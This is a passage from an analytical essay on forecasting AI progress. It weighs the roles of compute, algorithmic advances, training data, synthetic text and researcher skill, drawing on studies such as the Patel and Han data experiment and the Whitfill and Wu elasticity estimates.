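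One example is finding the best binary search tree, a structure for looking up stored items. The obvious method takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of items, n. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method that takes roughly n³ steps, and the same year Hu and Tucker reduced this to about n log n. For 1,000 items, the second advance cuts the number of steps from around a billion to around 10,000. A trend line drawn in 1970 would have missed both advances. Nobody has found a method with slower growth since 1971, so a trend line drawn in 1972 would have wrongly predicted further advances.

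The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Thompson and Sherry left out the small refinements that make a program two or three times faster without changing how its running time grows with input size, so they were bound to find progress in steps. Grace looked at the performance of working programs, in which many such refinements add up. Averages can also make occasional advances look like a steady trend. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) cites a median speed gain of 15 per cent a year for problems with a million inputs, but this kind of figure spreads a family's few advances evenly over its whole history. The same study found that nearly 80 per cent of families had never improved in how their memory use grows with input size.

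Language models probably have more in common with Grace's cases, since developers combine many changes to data, design and training and then measure the result. Linear programming, a standard technique for planning and scheduling, is an encouraging precedent for such steady work. Better algorithms made one widely used linear programming program more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995, according to a review cited in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

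However, some of the largest gains come from replacing the original problem with an easier one. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) points out that about half the problems in Thompson and Sherry's collection already have algorithms whose growth rate nobody can improve. Yet finding an approximate answer can reduce the computation by many further orders of magnitude. Settling for a good answer when the exact one takes too much computation is close to what Yudkowsky means by a different route. Because Thompson and Sherry excluded approximate methods, their count may understate how much such changes matter.

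In the 2021 discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of AI 2027, guessed that ordinary progress was slower than Cotra's average and that really important ideas came about once a decade. Suppose such ideas arrive at random, once a decade on average, and each makes compute 100 times more effective. The long-run average is then 1.6× a year, but any particular decade has a 37 per cent chance of no such idea and a 26 per cent chance of two or more, so the multiplier after ten years could easily be 1, 100 or 10,000.

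Physical compute is growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, it makes up for a missing hundredfold gain from new ideas in under three years. Ideas that arrive irregularly but have finite value make a compute-based forecast less precise, though the effect is smaller when compute is growing fast. The forecast fails only if AI needs an idea that more compute can't replace.

### Has the paradigm changed since 2020?

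Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky in 2021 that the dominant approach to AI doesn't change very often. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, and neural networks had been among the main contenders for most of the field's history. Paradigms may have changed faster before 2012, but Karnofsky thought this was probably because none of them was making much progress. Karnofsky considered a dramatically new approach possible by 2040 but didn't think anyone should confidently expect one.

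Karnofsky also defended a more modest use of Cotra's forecast, as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI would arrive. He argued that by the time a known route is affordable, someone will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one, so a new paradigm can only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky replied that the known route might not lead to transformative AI at all. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of the day, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what one might expect of a GPT-4.

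This was the most testable claim in the exchange, and the evidence has mostly gone against Yudkowsky. Models descended from that design now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours. Some doubt remains because, besides scaling up the design, developers added much more reinforcement learning, and many now use mixture-of-experts networks, which process each word with only part of the network. In 2021, Yudkowsky had mentioned mixture-of-experts as an idea that might not succeed, and classed it as an improvement within deep learning even if it did.

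In 2026, Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred. Alexander found only two changes in the trends. The size of training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra's forecast already took into account, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Alexander judged the second change interesting but too small to count as a new paradigm.

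Alexander gave Yudkowsky more credit for his reasoning about dates. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better in the meantime. So far the first possibility has held up, which was enough to make his shorter timeline look right.

Six years without a new paradigm is weak evidence that one isn't coming. In Yudkowsky's account, AI changed paradigm twice between Moravec's book in 1988 and the rise of deep learning around 2012, first from hand-built search to statistical learning, and then to large trained networks. That is roughly one change every 12 years. If changes arrived at random at that rate, a six-year period would have none about 60 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky also declined to predict when the next would come.

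The 2024 change is stronger evidence for the ideas view than Alexander's count implies. Whether to call it a "paradigm" is partly a matter of taste, but a forecaster who watched only compute would have missed it. Still, such a change need not invalidate a forecast, since it sped up progress for a while and left the basic method in place.

Several prominent researchers think a larger change is still needed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a 2025 interview that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research, because models generalise much worse than people. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long held that language models will not reach human-level intelligence at any size. He now works on systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves.

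LeCun argues that a model writing one word at a time has some chance, e, of making an error at each step, so its chance of avoiding errors for n steps is (1 − e)^n, which soon becomes tiny. The formula holds if e stays constant, but e has been falling quickly. If failures are equally likely at every point in a task, the time horizons of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 imply that the failure rate per minute of work fell about 180-fold from the first to the second. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier to long tasks. Sutskever's complaint is harder to test this way, since a model can do well on software tasks and still need far more practice than a person to learn something new.

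Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, made a different argument in 2025. He expects the decisive advance to come from an undiscovered method that will need much less training compute than language models do. Strong results from current models don't count against this, because they provide little evidence about what an unknown method could do. If Byrnes is right, H(t) may already exceed the hardware this method would require. The arrival date would then depend entirely on when someone discovers it, and more compute would matter only if it helped them do so.

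## The view that training data is a driver in its own right

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers whatever compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that data should be a third category, and that it accounts for a large part of what forecasters credit to algorithms.

OpenAI drew the same three-way division in 2018, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives each input its own annual growth rate, including 2× to 6× for algorithmic efficiency and 2.5× for dataset size. But estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include the effect of better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* acknowledges that its method cannot show whether models came to need less data for a given result because the data improved or because the algorithms became better at using it.

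### Qwen3, Llama 2 and the market for data

Millidge argues that very few recent changes to algorithms had a massive effect. The main one was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and even that depended heavily on having the right problems. Most other changes, such as better optimisers, made little difference compared with better data.

Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which perform far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having practically the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to the training data. Qwen3's datasets are larger and much closer to what people test, with vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, so it probably knows more about obscure material such as forum posts from 2008, which people don't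 test.

This comparison doesn't isolate data quality. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 6ND FLOP, so a larger dataset also requires more compute. Part of Qwen3's lead therefore comes from ordinary scaling.

Millidge also points to how much AI developers spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers as far as Millidge could tell. The money pays doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and it pays for reinforcement learning environments, such as close copies of the Airbnb and Amazon websites on which models can practise. Later figures also suggest heavy spending. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts data-related costs at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions, and 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, reports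 that the supplier Snorkel AI reached a valuation above $3.5 billion after its revenue rose 18-fold. This spending shows that developers expect data to be worth buying, but it doesn't show how much capability they gain from it.

Millidge proposed an experiment to settle whether the gains come from better training recipes or better data. It would hold compute fixed and train a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on data from each year. Millidge expected the gains to come from the datasets.

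### Crossing seven recipes with seven datasets

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and his co-author Han ran a fuller version in 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text collection. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and collection at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. Prediction error is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

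To calculate a multiplier, they first tried several model sizes at each compute budget and kept the one that best predicted unseen text from its own collection. They then plotted benchmark scores against compute, with one curve for each combination. They took the score that the 2019 reference reached at a given budget, found the smallest budget at which the newer curve reached that score, and divided the first budget by the second. For example, if the reference needs 10^19 FLOP and the newer collection needs 8.3 × 10^17, the multiplier is 12.

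| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Model recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

Better data contributed a factor of 3.24, about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han also found that improvements in data and in the recipe hardly depend on each other. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and a statistical model that added one effect for the recipe to one for the data explained 88 per cent of the variance in scores.

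That independence doesn't fully carry over to effective compute. If the two gains multiplied as savings in compute, changing both would give 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×, but the measured joint gain is only about 15×. Noise may explain part of the gap, since the grid had only one run per combination and the scores depend heavily on the learning rate. Still, a formula for effective compute multiplies gains, and improvements that add up in benchmark points at one budget don't necessarily multiply when converted into FLOP.

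Patel and Han acknowledge several limits. Their largest run used about a fifty-millionth of the compute of the largest known run. Small models can hold little, so carefully selecting text may help them more than it helps large ones. The benchmarks were easy and favoured ordinary English prose. Models trained on the Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and code, scored lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText, although the Pile's greater size should help at larger scales. Model research may also have mattered most by making larger runs possible, through changes that keep training stable and within memory limits. The benefit of those changes does not appear as a compute saving at 10^19 FLOP.

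The experiment also left out synthetic text and expert-written material, the data Millidge's argument from spending is about. Most of the collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The result therefore supports Millidge's bet for the selection of web text at small scale, but provides little evidence about the data developers now pay for.

The estimated contribution of data also depends on what is measured. In experiments that Epoch AI discusses, Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured prediction error and could account for all but about a threefold share of an estimated 22,000-fold gain with changes to algorithms alone. Data may have contributed more than that threefold share to capabilities, because text chosen to suit particular tasks can greatly raise scores on those tasks without making a model much better at predicting general text.

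### Filtering helps less when text is scarce

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested data at larger scales by fixing the training recipe and varying only the text. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens from each of two filtered web collections. It answered 37.3 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, after training on FineWeb-Edu, and 50.8 per cent after training on their own collection. Llama 2 of the same size scored 45.8 per cent with seven times the compute. Their best filter was a simple classifier that kept the 10 per cent of documents most like answers to instructions or posts on a Reddit forum for plain explanations.

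Datasets that did well in small training runs also did well in large ones. The results of ten curation methods at 2 × 10^19 FLOP had a correlation of 0.84 with their results at 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, and the correlation rose to 0.98 when the smaller runs used about 10^21 FLOP. This seems to support using a single multiplier for data in forecasts.

Two other studies found that the advantage of filtering fades as compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on images and captions, keeping only the best 10 per cent of the data helped at low compute and hurt at high compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found the same for language. It compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 per cent. The unfiltered text did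 worst with a small model, but it beat all five filtered versions when models had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes through the text. Large models also learned something from extra documents whose words were in random order, presumably because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

The results of Mohri and colleagues conflict with those of Li and colleagues mostly because the experiments were set up differently. At every scale, Li and colleagues filtered a pool 57 times as large as the amount of text the model would read, so even a strict filter left enough text for about one pass. Mohri and colleagues held the pool fixed while compute grew, so models trained on filtered text had to reread the same few documents many times. Filtering raises quality but reduces quantity, and the lost quantity matters more as compute outgrows the supply of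 text.

Mohri and colleagues project that at about 10^30 FLOP, training on all 240 trillion tokens in a large public copy of Common Crawl would beat training on one standard filtered version. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, and developers would reach it in just under five years if compute grew fivefold a year. The date is very rough because the projection extends results from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large. Filtering still helps for now, but Forethought counts it among the improvements that may bring little at the frontier. If so, a multiplier measured at 10^19 FLOP would overstate filtering's value there.

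### How much text is left

Extra tokens already count as training compute, which is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, while better tokens raise the efficiency multiplier. This distinction becomes less clear when text runs out, because more compute can then go only into larger models or repeated training on the same text.

The standard estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). They put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion, then adjusted for quality and repeated use. Only 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, is good enough to train on without a significant loss of performance, and training on it several times is worth at most about as much as having five times the text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of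 data* gives the resulting stock as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

The largest datasets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the full stock of 300 trillion tokens in just under four years. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. A training run that used all of it efficiently would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the largest known run. Developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run, and this would exhaust the stock sooner.

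These figures cover only public text written by people, so they leave out private text, images and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images and video are equivalent to another 1,650 trillion tokens, though nobody knows how well learning from video would carry over to other skills. The supply of data also varies by language. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028.

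Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) described reinforcement learning as limited by the number of useful environments, though developers were adding them quickly. People can build more environments on demand, but not another twenty years of web pages, so a forecaster would need a cost curve for environments instead of an estimate of a fixed stock.

### Text written by models

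Developers already extend the supply of training data with synthetic text. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), one public collection includes two trillion tokens of rephrased web text. An early worry was model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose variety and accumulate errors.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than a thousand models and found that the type of synthetic text matters a great deal. Training on rephrased web pages alone was no faster than training on the originals, but a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster when the data budget was large. Training on generated textbooks alone gave notably worse results than training on web text, and mixtures containing them showed some of the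 patterns that theories of model collapse predict. Rephrased text showed no such decline, but the study tested only one generation of models, not a long chain of them.

The speed-up of 5 to 10 times leaves out the cost of writing the synthetic text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it. If a model with N_r parameters rewrites a fraction R of the training text, the total bill is

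C = 6ND + 4·N_r·R·D

Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text in the training data grew with compute, from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32 per cent at 10^22 FLOP, where the mixture cut prediction error by about 7 per cent compared with natural text alone. For a model of 22 billion parameters, rewriting 32 per cent of the text adds less than 2 per cent to the compute required if the rewriter has 1.7 billion parameters, and 21 per cent if the rewriter is as large as the model.

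Some of this gain comes from the rewriter's training on better mathematics and code than the web pages contained. As with distillation, the total leaves out the compute used to train that earlier model. To limit the effect, Roberts and colleagues ran a second test with only 5 billion tokens of natural text. The rewriter was the same size as the final model and was trained on those same tokens, then tuned on a small set of rewrites from a stronger model. Mixtures with rewritten text still beat the best run on natural text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. So rephrasing does seem to help a model learn more from the same text.

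It is less clear how far synthetic data can stretch a fixed supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, gave a small model 200 million tokens of web text and as much computation as it could use. Adding 32 rephrasings of each document helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, and further rephrasings seemed unlikely to add much. Splitting each document and inserting written-out reasoning between the parts raised this to 1.80 times. With datasets growing 2.4-fold a year, a factor of 1.80 postpones the end of the supply by about eight months, so on this evidence rephrasing doesn't replace a growing web. Larger models may gain more from the technique, and mathematics and code are more promising because a program can check new problems and solutions.

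### Does data need its own term?

Under some conditions data quality fits into effective compute exactly. Suppose better text makes each token worth q of the old ones. The scaling law becomes

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(qD)^(−β)

If D′ = qD, then because training uses C = 6ND FLOP, 6ND′ = qC. This is the old problem with q times the compute, so the best achievable error is the one the old data would have given with qC FLOP. That makes q an ordinary efficiency multiplier, and a forecaster who only wants to project the total could label it "algorithms" without changing the projection.

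This works only while the developer can keep adding text. If the stock is worth U tokens, including the value of rereading, the error can't fall below E + B·(qU)^(−β), however large the model becomes. With β = 0.28, as in the scaling law example at the start, doubling the stock cuts the second term by 18 per cent, which no amount of compute can do. Roberts and colleagues account for this limit with a separate penalty for repetition. Without synthetic text, the penalty is zero until the model has read the T available tokens once, and P·(D/T − 1) after that, where P is a constant fitted to experiments. A forecast that runs past the late 2020s needs a term like this, or an explicit assumption that new sources of data will keep pace with compute.

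The multiplier also fails if q varies between skills or with compute, as it does for filtering. Millidge's Qwen3 example is mainly about variation between skills. Data aimed at mathematics and code may raise a mathematics test score as much as a thousandfold increase in compute would, but do nothing for a task nobody has prepared for. Using a single multiplier for both would make progress look far more general than it is.

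Giving data a separate term can move the forecast dates considerably. In the example at the start, compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, which closed a gap of four orders of magnitude in 3.7 years. Suppose better data accounted for two thirds of the efficiency growth, measured logarithmically, as in Patel and Han's experiment, and that this part of the growth stopped. Efficiency would then grow about 1.44-fold a year, and closing the gap would take 5.3 years. The delay would be longer if larger runs also lacked fresh text, and shorter if data matters less at the frontier, as the work on filtering suggests it might.

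Millidge concluded that AI which needs experts to cover every skill one by one still lacks something essential, and moved towards a later date for human-level AI. A commenter replied that an industry able to find missing skills, build training data for them and train the next model on it might still automate most jobs within a decade, especially as AI takes over parts of that process. The two positions differ mainly on how far training on some tasks improves performance on others. Outsiders can't easily measure this because developers don't say what they train their models on.

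Treating data separately also changes the debate about AI that speeds up its own development. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has noted that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by changing the dataset, training a model and checking the score. Epoch AI adds that a shortage of training compute may slow this kind of progress less than it slows work on new architectures, so better reinforcement learning environments might sustain rapid improvement by themselves. But each trial still takes compute, and the results on filtering show that the best dataset for a small trial may not be the best one for the largest run.

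## The view that researchers and institutions set the pace

People choose the training data, design the runs and judge which experiments to trust. If this skill is scarce, two developers with the same compute will build models of different quality, and a forecaster needs to know who has the chips as well as how many there are. Organisations would matter too, since they differ in how well they pick research directions, how much they publish and how much they can learn from others.

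AI researchers seem to think skill matters a great deal. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey in which Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one rather than the median one. The median guess was six times as fast. If efficiency normally triples each year, progress at six times that pace would multiply it by 3^6, or 729, in a year. Eight guesses about a hypothetical laboratory are weak evidence, but even a fraction of that effect would matter to a forecast.

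### What the same compute buys at different developers

The broadest evidence comes from Mertens and colleagues, whose study of 809 language models found that compute explains most of the performance of the very best ones. Their regression also estimates how far each developer's models score above or below what compute and release date predict. They call this difference the developer's "secret sauce" and convert it into a multiple of compute:

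M = 10^(ν/β)

Here ν is the developer's effect on the log-odds of a model's score, and β is the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. β is 0.789, and ν is 0.282 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. M is therefore about 2.3, which means a typical small developer would have needed about 2.3 times DeepSeek's compute to get the same score. The multiple is about 60 for Microsoft and slightly higher for Nvidia.

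The individual multiples for DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so imprecise that these developers may have no advantage over small ones. The ranking also changes with the sample. Across all 809 models, the coefficients imply that Meta is about twice as efficient as DeepSeek. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, they imply that DeepSeek is about seven times as efficient as Meta, and DeepSeek leads in the smaller half too. The order evidently depends on how the regression relates scores to compute.

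The developer effect also includes more than talent. It covers anything a company does consistently, such as using good datasets or using larger models as teachers. In the study's data, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15 per cent (after a correction for guessing) was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used about a fiftieth of the compute of the first model to reach that score. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down and distilling a model nearly four times its size, so the fiftyfold saving leaves out most of the compute behind the result.

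Models from the same developer also vary widely in how much they get from their compute. After the regression controls for developer and release date, a main developer's model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile. On a mathematics test, it gets 186 times as much. Specialisation probably explains some of this, since a model tuned for one purpose can do badly on a test of another. Still, gaps this wide make it hard for forecasters to treat a developer's skill as a stable number to multiply by its compute.

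For the best models, developer effects have mattered much less. They account for 0.3 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model. A forecaster who only wants to know when the frontier will reach a given level can therefore ignore most of the variation between developers, at least for models of that period.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

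People who think skill can make up for compute often cite DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, five months after Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia's H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100s Meta used but slower memory and slower links between chips.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours for training | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
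| Parameters used per token | 37 billion of 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Training compute | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Error on the Pile (bits per byte) | 0.548 | 0.542 |
| MMLU-Pro, before post-training | 64.4% | 52.8% |
| MATH, before post-training | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | 132 | 128 |

DeepSeek's GPU hours and the benchmark scores come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Llama's GPU hours come from Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, which reproduces Meta's figures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Llama's training compute. DeepSeek's training compute is calculated as 6ND, where N is the 37 billion active parameters and D is the 14.8 trillion training tokens. The index scores come from Epoch AI's pages *DeepSeek-V3* and *Llama 3.1-405B*.

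DeepSeek roughly matched Llama at predicting text and beat it on most tests, using about an eleventh of the chip time and less than a tenth of the arithmetic. If efficiency triples each year, an elevenfold reduction in chip time equals just over two years of progress.

Nearly all of the saving comes from one design choice. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts network, so it uses about one-eleventh as many parameters on each token as Llama, while the two models read similar amounts of text. Meta knew about mixture-of-experts designs but chose a standard network to keep training as stable as possible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates from DeepSeek's published design that training should have taken about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure, so no hidden trick is needed to explain the low figure. This supports the claim that organisations differ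 in judgement more than it supports the claim that they hold secret knowledge.

Several things complicate the comparison. DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text, and much of its lead is on tests of those subjects. Llama was slightly ahead on the Pile, which covers a broader range of text. DeepSeek also ran the benchmark tests itself. It trained the finished chat model on output from its own R1 reasoning models, which probably helped the chat model's index score. Five months of ordinary progress at a threefold annual rate would also account for a factor of 1.6.

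DeepSeek's widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is the price of 2.788 million GPU hours at an assumed $2 each. It excludes earlier research and test runs, which can cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, it spent between about $25 million and $58 million on research and development compute.

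### Can researchers replace compute?

Comparing finished models doesn't reveal what a laboratory could do with more researchers but the same number of chips. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a firm can replace one input with another. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers. If σ is 2, a firm that wants the most research for its money buys four times as much compute per researcher, and compute takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0.5, it buys about 1.4 times as much, and compute's share falls. If σ is 1, it buys twice as much, and the shares stay the same.

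The elasticity also determines how much extra researchers achieve when compute is fixed. The usual formula for research effort is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is research compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The table sets γ to 0.5 and starts from an effort of 1.

| Research labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
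| 10 times as much | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 100 times as much | 35 | 10 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | no ceiling | 5.0 | 1 |

Epoch AI has used the value of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, to argue that a shortage of compute would soon halt any explosion in software progress.

With equal weights the formula is symmetrical, so the table also gives the effect of adding compute while staff stays fixed. A low σ is usually an argument for compute bottlenecks, but it equally supports the view that researchers set the pace, because the scarcer input limits how much the other can add.

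In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to test how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. This gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and compute look like good substitutes.

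Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

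The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Laboratories bought so much more compute that its share of spending rose, as it would if compute and labor were substitutes. Experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Laboratories still devoted a larger share of spending to them, as they would if the experiments were essential.

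The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of how OpenAI split its compute between research and training in 2024, and they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute for every firm and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, where it cancels. The regression then estimates how staff numbers moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute, which is little evidence of how laboratories trade off researchers against experiments.

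Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs, whereas the earlier paper assumed that research used a third as much compute as final runs. A constant error in this ratio would not harm the estimates, but a change in the ratio over the decade could badly distort both. Among other problems, the headcounts include operations and product staff, many wages are imputed, and the model treats all researchers as equally good. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge these limits. Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the findings inconclusive.

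Even if σ were reliably known to be low, we still wouldn't know which input is scarcer. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier laboratories grow two- to threefold a year and that AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold. If researchers need raw compute, people are becoming the scarcer input. If they need near-frontier experiments, those are becoming scarcer still, because training runs grow fivefold a year and the number of such experiments the world's chips can support therefore falls by about a third annually. Forethought notes that this number has been falling for a decade without slowing algorithmic progress, which suggests that researchers can learn a good deal from smaller runs.

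A laboratory could learn more by giving its teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for simpler information, such as staff numbers by role and seniority, and spending on experiments. They found no public data on the compute that laboratories use to run AI researchers.

### How much compute past discoveries needed

If good ideas take little compute to test, skilled people with few chips can still find them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to the papers that introduced them, and added up the compute used in the reported experiments where the papers gave enough detail. The experiments for the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The largest known training run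 used about 12 million times as much compute.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no arithmetic, because they produce mathematically identical results more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory over many chips, required about 600 times the computing capacity of the machine used for the Transformer. About half of the innovations would have fitted within the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half would have fitted on eight H100s. Among those that took a meaningful amount of arithmetic, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much more slowly than in the largest training runs.

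These totals include only the compute reported in successful papers, not failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, or later tests at larger scale. Barnett therefore treats them as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but notes that researchers might have needed less if they had used it more sparingly.

Defenders of compute reply that the value of many innovations becomes clear only at scale. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory and helps large models most. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, so its value was not obvious at first. Josephson suggests that innovations of this kind account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) similarly argues that limits on compute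 would make efficiency gains harder to discover as well as to use.

The Transformer is Josephson's main example of an innovation that depends on compute, but Barnett counts it among those that took little compute to find. Eight chips were enough to find it, though its full advantage appeared only in much larger models. A team with little compute could therefore have discovered it without being able to measure how important it was.

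Good researchers may bridge that gap by predicting from small runs what will work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu include this ability in their formula as a multiplier, x. If a laboratory can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the full size as from the full run, x is 1,000 and each unit of research compute supports a thousand times as many useful experiments. They hold x constant, so it has no effect on their estimate of σ. But if laboratories differ in skill, the difference seems likely to show up in x. Josephson accepts that researchers extrapolate, but points out that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s.

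### Does talent follow compute, and do ideas spread?

Another reply is that talented researchers join the laboratories with the most chips. Staff and compute have grown together at the leading laboratories, but this would also happen if investors paid for chips because a team was already good. The direction of causation matters to a forecast only if the two stop growing together, for instance if compute growth slows while talented people keep arriving. Headcount is also a poor measure of talent. Extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with an exponent λ. When λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

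Defenders also argue that ideas spread quickly, so no laboratory keeps an advantage in know-how for long. Epoch AI finds that the best models with downloadable weights trail the best models overall by three months on average. If know-how spreads that fast, differences between developers affect who leads far more than they affect when the frontier reaches a given level of capability.

But a follower can match a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. They also looked for signs that followers need less research, since a company that already knows what works should run fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and a test of three companies is weak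 evidence either way. Mertens and colleagues take the developer effects as a sign that know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume.

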